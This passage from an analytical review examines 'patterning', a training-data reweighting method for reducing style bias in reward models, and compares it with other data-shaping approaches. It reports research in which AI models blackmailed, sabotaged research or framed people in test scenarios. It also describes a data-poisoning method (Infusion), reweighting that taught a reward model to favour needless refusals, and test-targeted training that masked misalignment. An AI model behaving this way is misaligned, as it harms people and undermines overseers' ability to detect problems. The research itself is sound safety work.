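| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Target (2, −1, −2), strength 250 | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
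| Target (4, −1, −2), strength 100 | 80.8 | 69.8 | 51.5 | 67.4 | 77.2 |

With the main target, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points (standard error 1.2), from below chance to above it. Accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0 points. Because RM-Bench weights the three groups equally, the two changes nearly cancelled, and the overall score fell by 0.4. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17.

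The Normal score best measures how well the model judges content, since style gives no help there. It fell by 1.5 points, so although the retrained model relied less on style, it did not become better at judging content. Reducing the bias can still be worthwhile, because a language model trained against the reward model then gains less from simply writing longer answers.

The results also differ greatly between subjects, which the averages don't show. On chat prompts, Easy and Hard accuracy ended up almost equal, at 65.5% and 65.9%. On code, Hard accuracy rose only from 29.1% to 29.4%, so the bias there barely changed.

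The table's last row shows another target that Wang and colleagues tried. It produced about two thirds of the gain on Hard with half the loss on Easy. The RewardBench 2 score fell by 0.2 points with a standard error of 0.6, a change too small to distinguish from zero. A developer who cared about general quality might well prefer this target.

### Tracing a side effect to its source

The worst side effect was on prompts that sound dangerous but deserve an answer, where the bias towards long answers became a bias towards short ones. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy comparisons, where a detailed reply competes with a shorter refusal, and by 16.8 points on Normal. It rose from 74.9% to 89.1% on Hard, where the reply is shorter than the refusal.

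Every patterning weight belongs to a particular training pair, so Wang and colleagues could look for the cause in the data. They suspected that reducing the weight of long answers would hurt wherever the right answer is a full reply and the wrong one a brief refusal. They searched the training pairs for phrases typical of refusals and compared the average weights:

| Training pairs | Number | Average weight |
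|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 74,508 | 0.97 |
| Only the chosen answer is a refusal | 2,384 | 0.96 |
| Only the rejected answer is a refusal | 3,466 | 0.51 |
| As above, with the chosen answer more than twice as long | 2,112 | 0.27 |

The 2,112 pairs in the last row teach a reward model when refusing is a mistake. In one, a user asks for a story in which two characters safely put out a campfire. The chosen answer tells the story, and the rejected one begins "I cannot provide a description of how to smother a campfire." Patterning had removed most of the weight from such pairs. More than a quarter of them had negative weights, and swapping their answers trained the model to prefer the refusal.

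Length explains only part of this. Pairs with a similar difference in length but no refusal on the rejected side had an average weight of 0.56. Wang and colleagues estimate that length accounts for about 60% of the reduction and the rest is specific to refusals. Nearly all the affected pairs came from WildGuard, a safety dataset that includes harmless requests phrased to look suspicious.

To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues reset the weights of these 2,112 pairs to 1, left the other weights unchanged, and retrained with five seeds. The fall on Easy shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the fall on Normal from 16.8 to 4.5. Fewer than 3% of the training pairs were therefore responsible for about two thirds of the damage. They did not identify the source of the rest. They also did not reset a comparison group of other low-weighted pairs, which would have shown how much of the recovery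 depended on choosing these 2,112.

The correction did not weaken the debiasing. Accuracy on Hard rose 14.6 points across the whole benchmark, the drop on RewardBench 2 stayed at 1.4 points, and the three groups averaged about 68.1%, compared with 66.9% for the original model. The pseudo-inverse alone could not have produced this correction, because the average Easy loss does not distinguish a model that has stopped rewarding length from one that has started to reward refusals. The researchers needed the benchmark's results for each subject and some idea of what to look for.

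### A target with fifteen observables

Wang and colleagues then built the distinction into the target. They divided RM-Bench into five categories, counting the two kinds of safety prompt separately, and used the Easy, Normal and Hard losses in each. In every category, the new target raised the Easy loss and lowered the Hard loss by the same amount, and left the Normal loss unchanged. The amount was 2 for code, 1.5 for chat and 1 for each of the other three categories. They set the strength to 350.

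| Category | Easy, original | Easy, 3 observables | Easy, 15 observables | Hard, original | Hard, 3 observables | Hard, 15 observables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 | 65.5 | 88.5 | 29.9 | 65.9 | 42.0 |
| Code | 73.0 | 73.2 | 70.9 | 29.1 | 29.4 | 31.2 |
| Maths | 88.7 | 77.3 | 71.5 | 21.4 | 35.2 | 44.1 |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1 | 92.8 | 98.3 | 96.9 | 99.8 | 97.7 |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3 | 52.2 | 94.6 | 74.9 | 89.1 | 84.7 |

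The collapse did not recur. On prompts that should get an answer, Easy accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, and the pairs with short refusals now had about the same weights as the rest of the data. Across RM-Bench, Hard accuracy rose by 10.2 points, less than with the simpler target. But Easy accuracy fell by only 5.6 points, and the overall score rose by 1.7.

The changes were not proportional to those the designers requested. Code had the largest requested change, but its Hard accuracy rose by 2.1 points, with a standard error of 2.2. The requested change for maths was half as large, and its Hard accuracy rose by 22.7 points.

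The finer target also reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 by more, 4.3 points. It required a larger intervention, with negative weights for 18.1% of the pairs. Most of these roughly 13,500 pairs probably had sensible labels, so swapping their answers could easily make a reward model worse at things that RM-Bench does not measure.

Patterning gave more weight than average to OffsetBias, a set of 8,304 pairs that other researchers had built to counter style bias, although the calculation used no information about where the pairs came from. It gave less weight to Magpie Ultra, a set of 22,624 pairs in which the chosen answers come from an instruction-tuned model and the rejected ones from a base model. Wang and colleagues found these pairs fairly reasonable, and judging by the susceptibilities, most would probably help on RM-Bench. But they tended to help most on Easy, so a target that raised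 the Easy loss reduced their weight. A designer can therefore lose useful data because it also reinforces the bias. Nobody has tested whether this contributed to the fall on RewardBench 2.

On these figures, the simpler target with 2,112 weights reset by hand looks at least as good as the finer one. It gained more on Hard and lost less on RewardBench 2, though its RM-Bench average was about half a point lower.

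### Suppressing features without retraining

Wang and colleagues compare their results with those of Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, who changed the reward model's internal activity and left its weights alone. Their method, also called SteerRM, uses sparse autoencoders that other researchers had already trained on the underlying language model. It has three steps:

1. Generate 500 pairs of answers with the same wording, one with Markdown and one without.
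2. Find the autoencoder features that are consistently more active on the Markdown versions, and keep the top ten.
3. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, set those features to zero and rebuild the layer's activity from the rest.

Sun and colleagues tested this on six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. Accuracy on Hard rose by 3.4 to 10.3 points, 7.3 on average, while accuracy on Easy fell by 5.1 on average. In another test, they found the features using pairs from RM-Bench itself, which makes that test a closer match for patterning. The table compares changes in accuracy, in percentage points. Tulu and Skywork are two of the six reward models.

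| Method | Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning, 3 observables | Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 |
| Patterning, 15 observables | Gemma 2 9B | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 |
| SteerRM, features from generated pairs | Tulu | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | +1.6 |
| SteerRM, features from RM-Bench pairs | Skywork | −6.9 | −0.5 | +13.2 | +2.0 |
| SteerRM, features found in Skywork | Tulu | −37.7 | −10.4 | +28.4 | −6.5 |

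Wang and colleagues put the strongest gain reported by Sun and colleagues at 13.2 points and call their own gain of 14.2 comparable. The comparison is fair on Hard alone, but SteerRM lost half as much accuracy on Easy and improved the overall score. Its strongest gain was also larger than 13.2 points. When Sun and colleagues suppressed features found in Skywork while running Tulu, Hard accuracy rose by 28.4 points, although the model got worse at almost everything else. They also tried a cruder method on Skywork, subtracting the average difference in activity between formatted and plain answers, which raised Hard to 81.5% and cut Easy to 20.8%. Because a method can raise Hard accuracy simply by reversing the bias, the other columns matter as much.

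The comparison is limited because the two groups used different reward models and Sun and colleagues did not report results on RewardBench 2. SteerRM suppresses the reward model's response to Markdown, while patterning with three observables mostly corrected for length, so using both might help more than either alone. SteerRM requires far less setup, but it needs a suitable autoencoder and must intervene every time the model scores an answer. Patterning produces an ordinary reward model that needs no further adjustment.

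### Reusing the weights on other models

Calculating the response matrix took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. It required evaluating the loss on every training pair at each of 400 draws, about 30 million evaluations in total. An ordinary training run goes through the pairs only once. The same matrix can be reused for new targets, but each target needs its own retraining run.

Wang and colleagues tried to get more use out of this computation by training three other reward models on the data reweighted for Gemma 2 9B, without measuring any new susceptibilities. The table shows the changes relative to each model's own baseline.

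| Model | Observables | Easy | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 | −17.7 | +16.0 | −1.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3 | −16.0 | +13.6 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | −2.1 | +2.8 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 15 | −9.3 | +8.3 | −1.0 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | −1.1 | +6.7 | +2.1 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | −3.9 | +1.9 | −1.4 | −4.8 |

Within the Gemma family, most of the effect carried over to a model less than a quarter of the size and to one three times as large. This suggests that the weights reflect a property of the data that affects several models. It also suggests that a developer could measure a small model and train a large one, although nobody has tried this with a size difference much greater than threefold.

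The results for Llama were much weaker. The gain of 2.8 points on Hard has a standard error of 1.6, so it could be due to chance. SteerRM, using features from a Llama autoencoder, gained 9.2 points on a reward model with the same architecture. The fifteen-observable weights gave Llama little of the benefit and still did the full harm, lowering its RewardBench 2 score by 4.8 points. The harm from these weights seems to vary less between models than the debiasing does.

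### How far the evaluation can be trusted

RM-Bench both defined the target and measured success. Its answers never entered the training data, but Wang and colleagues chose the weights to change the losses on the same comparisons they later used for testing. They also selected the target and strength partly by results on that benchmark. They could have calculated the weights from half the prompts and tested on the other half. Without such a split, it is unclear how much of the gain would appear on new prompts of the same kind.

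RewardBench 2 is a more independent check because its prompts and answers were not used in the response matrix. However, Wang and colleagues consulted it when choosing settings, and they describe it as a validation benchmark rather than a held-out test. Its results may therefore somewhat understate the loss in performance. The five seeds show how much the outcome varies between training runs, but all five used the same weights, so the standard errors do not include any error in the susceptibilities.

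A target based on a benchmark also covers only the biases that the benchmark varies. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose and refine descriptions of possible biases in reward models. They found that a leading open reward model often favoured answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. RM-Bench does not measure either separately.

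Correcting one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model with a length penalty. The Llama model's answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in accuracy appeared when they trained without the penalty.

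Lamparth and colleagues also proved that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or goes too far. Training moves a language model towards whatever answers the reward model scores highly, and these may be unlike any in the fixed set. The researchers recommend using the corrected reward model to train a language model or to choose among many generated answers, then measuring changes in several traits, including length, confidence and flattery. They reviewed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to establish a successful correction.

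Wang and colleagues did not run such a test on their debiased reward models, though they suggest using the behaviour of the trained language model as a future target. A limited version need not take many resources. Fein and colleagues reduced length bias by removing a single direction from a reward model's final layer, then had each of five corrected models choose among 64 answers to every maths problem. The average correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of correct choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

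## What this adds to ordinary dataset engineering

Developers already have several ways to change what a model learns from its data, and most need far less compute than the 2,000 chip-hours that Wang and colleagues used for one response matrix. Patterning is worth the extra compute only if it does something those methods can't, or does what they do noticeably better.

| Method | Aim | Measurement | Change | Main cost |
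|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering and curation | Better examples, as people or models judge them | Quality or type of each example | Which examples stay and which new ones come in | Labour and new data |
| Domain-mixture weighting | Good overall performance | Performance under different mixtures | The share of each source | Training runs to find the shares |
| Influence functions | Low loss on chosen test examples | Slopes of the losses at the trained weights | Which examples stay, or how much they count | Gradients for every example |
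| Feature-based prediction | More or less of a named concept | Features active in chosen and rejected answers | The data, or the training signal itself | An interpreted model and a pass over the data |
| Written documents | Good behaviour and the reasons for it | Misbehaviour in tests | New text added to training | A capable model to write and revise the text |
| Patterning | A shift in the posterior averages of chosen observables | Covariances across sampled weights | The weight of each example | Sampling, then a retraining run per target |

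### Filtering, mixing and scoring examples

Curation has by far the best results for style bias in reward models. Wang and colleagues cite Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of open reward models whose developers collected 40 million preference pairs and selected 26 million of them. The best model was built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained with the 40-million-pair set. It scores 93.5% on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons and 97.6% on its Easy ones. An earlier reward model from the same developers, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 49.3% on Hard. Patterning reached 56.6% with a different base model and about one five-hundredth as many pairs.

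Wang and colleagues reply that good preference data is expensive and that human intuition limits how finely anyone can shape a model by choosing examples. They also say patterning can be added to curation, because a developer can reweight a curated dataset. That is true, but the best curated model has a gap of only four points between Easy and Hard, so little of this particular bias is left to remove. The case for patterning is stronger when a developer cannot get more data.

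Domain-mixture weighting treats each source of data as a unit. DoReMi, for example, adjusts the proportions of the sources in pretraining data. DORM, a related method for preference data, learns a weight for each dataset and aims to limit the effect of noisy data. Patterning instead gives each pair its own weight.

Across the seven sources in the Skywork data, the average weight under the three-observable target ranged from 0.64 for WildGuard to 1.10 for one of the Magpie datasets. These averages imply that differences between sources account for only about 5% of the variation in the weights. Within WildGuard, the average was 0.96 for pairs with harmful prompts and 0.43 for pairs with harmless prompts, a difference that cannot be captured by a single weight for the source. In this case the finer weighting did harm, because the low weights on harmless prompts led the reward model to favour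 needless refusals.

Influence functions come closest to patterning. They estimate how much a test loss would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a test loss φ and a training example with loss ℓ, the estimate is, up to a constant,

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

where ∇ stands for the list of slopes at the trained weights and H describes the curvature of the average training loss. An example helps if the weight changes that fit it better also lower the test loss, and changes in flat directions count for more. LESS, a data-selection method, uses influence to choose examples for instruction tuning. Other researchers have used it to prune preference data and to detect biased labellers.

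Bayesian influence functions replace this formula with a covariance across the posterior, which avoids calculating H. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their susceptibilities are quantities of this kind, and that patterning can be read as influence-based curation "at the level of the posterior rather than the point estimate". The point estimate is the single setting of the weights that training reached. They see two remaining differences, which are that patterning targets a posterior average and that it produces a weight for every pair instead of a selection.

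Like patterning, Infusion, a 2026 method described by Wang and colleagues, works backwards from a wanted behaviour. It uses influence functions to calculate edits to a small fraction of the training documents so that a retrained model shows that behaviour. Its developers present it as a data-poisoning attack, and its effects also carry over between architectures.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

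Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, took a different route. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict what a language model would learn from a preference dataset before training on it. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Their data was Dolci, an open collection of about 260,000 pairs. The version of their method that surveys the whole dataset has four main steps:

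1. Run both answers in each pair through the model and record which sparse-autoencoder features are active.
2. Group features that tend to be active together, so that each group stands for a broader concept.
3. Group pairs whose answers involve similar concepts, ignoring which answer people chose.
4. For each concept and each group of pairs, measure how much more often the concept appears in chosen answers than in rejected ones, and compare this with the rest of the dataset.

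The comparison in the last step removes dataset-wide tendencies, such as chosen answers being longer and so activating more features.

To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues sampled answers from a Llama 3.1 8B model before and after DPO and measured how much each concept had changed. The predictions had an R² of 0.9, so they accounted for 90% of the variation between concepts. A second version, which predicts changes for particular kinds of prompt, had an R² of 0.58. Many of those kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data. The prompts came from Dolci itself, so these figures are weaker evidence about unfamiliar prompts. Neither patterning paper gives a comparable figure for how closely the observables moved to their targets.

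The method also revealed problems in the data. Some chosen answers complied with harmful requests presented as fiction, while the rejected answers refused. After DPO, models from several families complied with harmful requests more often, even though their general capabilities improved. One of these was Olmo, which the research institute Ai2 trained on Dolci. According to Ai2 (2026), Goodfire could trace the regression to individual pairs because the institute publishes the chosen and rejected answers, the intermediate checkpoints and the training recipes. Few outside researchers could do the same for a commercial model.

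Another group of pairs rewarded stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* points out that no one would think to write a test for this. Patterning could not have found it, because a designer has to choose the observables before measuring anything.

Fixing the problems proved harder than finding them. Bhalla and colleagues compared four interventions: filtering the data, steering the model's internal activity during training, adding a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour so that the model doesn't learn it as a general habit, and reward shaping. Reward shaping subtracts a multiple of a concept's score from the training reward:

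new reward = old reward − λ × concept score

In models with 7 to 70 billion weights, it restored refusals of harmful requests most consistently and kept much of the gain in capability. Filtering can only stop a model from learning something, whereas a larger λ (or a negative one, for a wanted concept) can push the model further than the data would. The prompting method did not consistently improve refusals.

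The best intervention lowered the average for each of four rarer behaviours, but only the reduction in invented web links was statistically significant. Using a text search to remove the unwelcome fan fiction did not stop DPO from making the model more willing to write it. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to links between concepts. Their theory treats concepts as independent, but when they targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds changed too.

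Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, which names patterning among the company's inspirations, explains that no form of reweighting can separate lessons taught by the same example. A model trained on maths solutions written in pirate slang gets better at maths and also starts to talk like a pirate. Giving those examples less weight weakens both lessons. Reward shaping is meant to target one lesson within an example, but the formatting results show that it can be imprecise.

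### Writing new examples

Reweighting can only use examples that a developer already has. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic wrote new ones. They wanted to stop Claude, the company's model, from misbehaving in fictional scenarios that tempt it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases on average, and they trained it on several kinds of text:

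| Added training text | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice resembled the test much less than the scenarios did, yet it matched their best result with one twenty-eighth of the text. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit. Training on scenarios like those in the test had lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour on held-out audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect while leaving most of it in place.

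Their warning also applies to patterning when, as in the reward-model study, the same benchmark sets the target and measures the result.

In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. Reweighting can't make that kind of improvement because it doesn't change the text of the examples.

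Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. In one experiment this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such training persisted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training a model on documents about misaligned AI systems tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about aligned systems had scores similar to those of models trained on documents about misaligned ones. The two studies used different models, documents and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but a developer can't assume that training on such documents will have a lasting effect.

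Susceptibilities could help designers choose new text. The covariance formula works for any example, even one outside the training set, so a designer could score candidate documents before training on them. Neither patterning paper includes a test of this on written documents, and designers would still need to write the documents well.

### Whether patterning targets internal structure

Wang and Murfet distinguish patterning from data curation and influence functions by its target, the mechanisms that form inside a network. Curation usually targets validation loss or benchmark accuracy, and influence functions target predictions.

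Wang and Murfet's own experiments fit the description fairly well, since one concerned a known circuit and the other the complexity of two known rules. But the largest application used benchmark losses, a kind of quantity that Wang and Murfet had assigned to other methods. Wang and colleagues answer that the posterior average of such a loss still reflects how the model computes its scores.

A model with a single weight shows how far this answer goes. Let w be the weight's distance from its trained value, and suppose that it varies across the posterior with mean 0 and variance s², following a bell curve. Write the observable as aw + bw² and the loss on a training example as cw + dw², leaving out constants. Their covariance is

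Cov = ac s² + 2bd s⁴

The first term depends only on slopes and is the ordinary influence function in another form. The second depends on the curvature of the landscape. If all four coefficients are 1 and s is 0.1, the terms are 0.01 and 0.0002, so curvature contributes about 2%. For the loss of a single attention head, a is 0 and only the curvature term remains, but a is generally nonzero for a benchmark loss.

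In a real network, billions of small curvature terms could add up, and the posterior need not follow a bell curve, so the averages may contain more structural information than this example suggests. However, the sampler settings are a reason to doubt this. Wang and colleagues used nβ = 300 and a pull of strength γ = 50,000 towards the trained weights. In any direction where the curvature of the average loss is below about 170, the pull confines the weights more than the data does. If most directions are that flat, the first term is close to a simple comparison of gradients, which takes much less compute.

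Calculating weights for the same target from ordinary influence functions could settle part of this. If they matched the patterning weights, the posterior would have added little. Examining the retrained reward models would also help. Wang and colleagues studied the training weights and the resulting accuracies but did not look for a change in the models' internal computation. Until someone does, their result is good evidence that patterning can change a measured behaviour but weak evidence that it targeted a mechanism.

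### Finding examples a person would miss

If patterning only reduced the weight of long answers, a word count could replace it. Wang and colleagues tested this in an appendix with weights based on length alone. For each pair, they calculated z, the number of standard deviations by which the chosen answer's advantage in words exceeded the average. They then set

weight = 0.966 − 2.47 z

for pairs with z between −1 and 1, and gave all other pairs a weight of 1. The table shows accuracy in per cent from a single training run for each row.

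| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| Patterning, three observables | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 72.5 |
| Length-only weights | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

The length rule reversed the bias. Hard accuracy rose by 30.0 points and ended well above Easy accuracy, which fell by 41.3 points. The RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 for patterning.

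The rule was also much stronger than the intervention it was meant to match. Wang and colleagues got the slope of 2.47 by dividing the standard deviation of the patterning weights, 0.563, by their correlation with length, 0.228. A straight-line rule with the same spread as those weights would have a slope of only 0.563. With the steeper slope, a pair at z = 1 gets a weight of −1.5 and one at z = −1 gets 3.4. Every pair with z between about 0.4 and 1 has its answers swapped, so it is unsurprising that the model learned to prefer short answers.

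Wang and colleagues say that they did not tune this baseline and that a different slope might give a stable trade-off. If a gentler slope shrank the rule's gains and losses by the same proportion, a version that matched patterning's gain of 12.2 points on Hard would lose about 3.8 points on RewardBench 2, more than patterning's 1.5. But damage often grows faster than the strength of an intervention, so a gentler rule could lose less than that. The experiment rules out one crude length rule, but it doesn't show whether a tuned one would come close to patterning.

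There is better evidence that the calculation picks up more than length. With the fifteen-observable target, the weights had almost no correlation with word count, yet Hard accuracy rose by 10.2 points. The bracket experiment also identified strings that a person might well have used for the opposite purpose. But no one has asked people to choose examples for the same goal and compared the results. In both experiments, the researchers also had to know what problem they wanted to fix, whereas Bhalla and colleagues' method can reveal problems nobody was looking for.

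### Handling linked goals together

Most ways of scoring examples rank them by one goal at a time. This can cause trouble when the same examples affect several goals. Suppose a designer wants to lower loss A by 1 and leave loss B unchanged, and has measured four examples:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility of A | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Susceptibility of B | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
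| Change in weight, scoring by A alone | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Change in weight, pseudo-inverse | −0.33 | 0.17 | −0.17 | 0.33 |

Scoring examples by A alone lowers A by 1 as requested, but also lowers B by 0.8. The pseudo-inverse lowers A by 1 and leaves B unchanged. It does this by giving example 3 less weight and example 2 more, which no ranking by A alone would do, because example 2 slightly raises A.

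This correction addresses a problem Bhalla and colleagues had, where changing one kind of formatting also changed others. With an observable for each kind, a designer could ask for less bold text and the same number of tables. But the correction covers only the listed goals, so it could not prevent the three-observable target's side effect on refusals.

The correction also does not depend on singular learning theory. It is linear algebra that works on any table of scores, so a designer could fill the table with ordinary influence estimates and invert it the same way. Wang and colleagues did not compare the full calculation with weights calculated without the correction. The bracket and induction experiments used shortcuts, so only the reward-model study relied on the correction.

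### What the same compute could buy

Wang and Murfet count a backward pass as three forward passes, so training a reward model once on the 74,508 pairs takes the equivalent of about 300,000 forward passes. The 30 million evaluations behind the response matrix therefore take roughly as much compute as 100 training runs. With the same compute, a developer could try 100 versions of a length rule or a data mixture and keep the best, but would need to evaluate it on a test set that wasn't used to choose it.

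No one has published such a comparison. It would give every method the same reward model, the same pairs, and the same compute, counting tuning runs, then test them all on a benchmark that none had used. Useful baselines would include a tuned length rule, feature-based filtering, and influence functions combined with the pseudo-inverse that patterning uses. The last would be the most informative because it differs from patterning only in how it estimates the response to each example.

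For now, a developer who can describe the unwanted examples should first try a filter or a simple reweighting. One who lacks good examples will gain more from collecting or writing them. Patterning is most attractive when a benchmark can measure a problem, nobody can say which examples cause it, and the existing data contains enough variety to correct it. It also becomes more practical with reuse. If a response matrix that takes 100 training runs serves ten targets, it averages ten runs per target, and applying the weights to other models in the same family would spread those runs further.

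## Where the comparison with inverse problems breaks down

Patterning works backwards from a wanted result to the data that would produce it. Mathematicians call a calculation that runs from effects back to causes an inverse problem. CT scanning is a familiar example. The scanner sends X-rays through the body at many angles and measures how much of each beam gets through. Given a map of the body's density, a computer could predict these readings by adding up the density along each beam. The scanner's computer has to do the reverse and work out the map from the readings.

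In the early twentieth century, the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions that make such a problem well posed:

- Existence: there is a solution.
- Uniqueness: there is only one.
- Stability: a small change in the measurements changes the solution only slightly.

A scan of four cells, arranged in a square, shows how uniqueness, existence and stability can fail. Suppose the beams measure the total density of each row and each column, and all four totals are 1. The cells on one diagonal could have density 1 and the other two density 0, or the reverse, so the solution isn't unique. If a faulty detector changes one column total to 2, no solution exists, because the row totals add up to 2 and the column totals to 3. Stability fails when two beams follow almost the same path. Only the small difference between their readings shows what lies where the paths diverge, and a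 slight error can be larger than that difference.

### Which of the two tasks is the inverse one

Training turns data into weights, so inverting it would mean recovering the data from the weights. Interpretability studies how the network computes its outputs, so it isn't the inverse of training, even though people often describe it as reverse engineering. A researcher who finds an induction circuit has learned something about that computation but still doesn't know which documents the network was trained on.

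Elliott and Murfet call interpretability the forward problem and patterning the inverse one. In their account, a training distribution determines a posterior over the weights, which in turn determines the averages of the chosen observables. Interpretability follows these steps forward, calculating the averages and how they respond to data. Patterning starts with the desired averages and works back through both steps to a training distribution, so it does invert the map from data to behaviour, or at least the part that the observables measure.

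These labels fit the calculation better than they fit the interpretation that follows it. A researcher with a response matrix still has to infer what structure produced it, much as the scanner's computer infers density from the beams. This is also an inverse problem, but solving it does not solve patterning, which works back from structure to data.

The two tasks are "dual" only in the sense that they use the same response matrix. Its singular value decomposition pairs patterns in the data with groups of observables. Someone reading the network starts with a data pattern and asks which observables respond to it. A designer starts with the observables and uses the same pairing to find the data pattern, dividing by the singular value that links the two. Duality is stronger in plane projective geometry, where exchanging "point" and "line" turns any theorem into another theorem. No comparable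 rule turns a finding about a network's structure into a finding about how to train it. Baker and colleagues had already matched one component of the matrix to the induction circuit, but Wang and Murfet still had to retrain networks to learn whether reweighting the paired data would strengthen the circuit.

### Whether suitable data exists

A scanner's readings come from a real body, so a true density map always exists, even if noise prevents any map from fitting the readings exactly. A designer, by contrast, may specify a network that is impossible to train. For example, none of the one-layer networks in the bracket study learned the nesting rule, and perhaps no training set would have taught it to them.

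The response matrix supports a weaker test, which checks whether any reweighting reaches the target to first order. With few observables and many examples, almost every target passes. Wang and colleagues assume that the rows of their matrix are independent, which is reasonable with 3 or 15 observables and 74,508 training pairs. Every target then has an exact solution in theory. The same would almost certainly be true of a random matrix of the same shape, so passing is weak evidence of what training can achieve. In the fifteen-observable experiment, the largest change they requested was for code, where accuracy on the Hard comparisons hardly moved.

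Some solutions to the linear equation also correspond to no possible dataset. The equation allows both positive and negative changes to an example's share of the data but doesn't require the share to stay at or above zero, so a solution can reduce the share of an example that is already absent. Elliott and Murfet point out that susceptibilities are well defined even for such changes.

Physicists face a similar question in inverse design, where they choose the make-up of a material to give it the properties they want. They can set two properties separately only if the properties respond differently to the available adjustments. *Fully independent response in disordered solids* tests for this by linearising the response of several properties at once, much as the response matrix does. It finds that the mechanical properties of disordered solids always respond independently, across a wide range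 of systems, target properties and adjustable parameters. This gives some support to the idea that large systems with many parts are flexible, but it may not carry over to patterning, which adjusts a network's weights only indirectly, through data. Neither patterning paper surveys which structures data can reach.

### Whether the solution is unique

A doctor may not know where a tumour is if two density maps fit the same scan, but a designer can use either of two datasets that would produce the same wanted structure. The three-observable target for the reward model gave three equations with 74,508 unknowns, which leaves 74,505 independent ways to change the weights without affecting the predicted result. The pseudo-inverse picks the smallest solution, but a designer can instead pick one that protects something else.

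Uniqueness matters more when several structures produce the same measurements. The observables in the reward-model study reduced a network with nine billion weights to 3 or 15 numbers, so many different networks must give the same numbers. More text or preference pairs would not fix this, because the observables leave out the information needed to tell those networks apart.

Elliott and Murfet "take for granted" that the loss landscape around a trained network encodes its internal structure. They also note that a rich enough collection of averages determines the whole probability distribution, so in principle a researcher could remove the ambiguity about the posterior by measuring more. That would still leave open whether the posterior identifies a single internal structure.

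Elliott and Murfet describe a result that gives some theoretical support for the link in a simpler setting. It concerns noisy Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a table of rules with some randomness. Suppose the program has a controller and two subroutines, each responsible for its own class of symbols. Then each part of the response matrix that relates one subroutine to the other's symbols is the sum of at most two simple tables of the kind produced by singular value decomposition. The result shows that a program with this structure produces a matrix of this form, but a designer would need the converse, that only a program with this structure can produce such a matrix.

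Adding observables separates more structures but makes the calculation harder. If a designer adds a requirement to the existing ones, the smallest change in the data that meets them all either stays the same or grows. The reward-model results fit this. The standard deviation of the training weights was 0.56 with three observables and 0.92 with fifteen, although the intervention strength and the requested changes also differed. A designer who wants to rule out unwanted structures may therefore have to accept larger changes to the data.

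### Whether the solution is stable

The coupling is the strength of the link between a data pattern and its group of observables. With a coupling of 0.1, changing the data by one unit moves the observables by 0.1, so a target of 1 needs a change of 10. If the designer measures the coupling with an error of 0.05, the calculated change could be as low as 6.7 or as high as 20. A change of 20 would move the observables by 2, twice the target.

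In tomography, engineers usually know the couplings well, and most of the error is in the readings. With a known coupling of 0.1 and a reading of 1 that could be off by 0.05, the answer lies between 9.5 and 10.5. In patterning, the target is exact because the designer chose it, and the error is in the couplings. If the target is 1 and the coupling of 0.1 could be off by 0.05, the answer lies anywhere between about 6.7 and 20.

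Ridge regularisation limits this damage by avoiding division by very small numbers. For a coupling c, the pseudo-inverse multiplies the target by 1/c. The ridge version multiplies it by

c / (c² + r)

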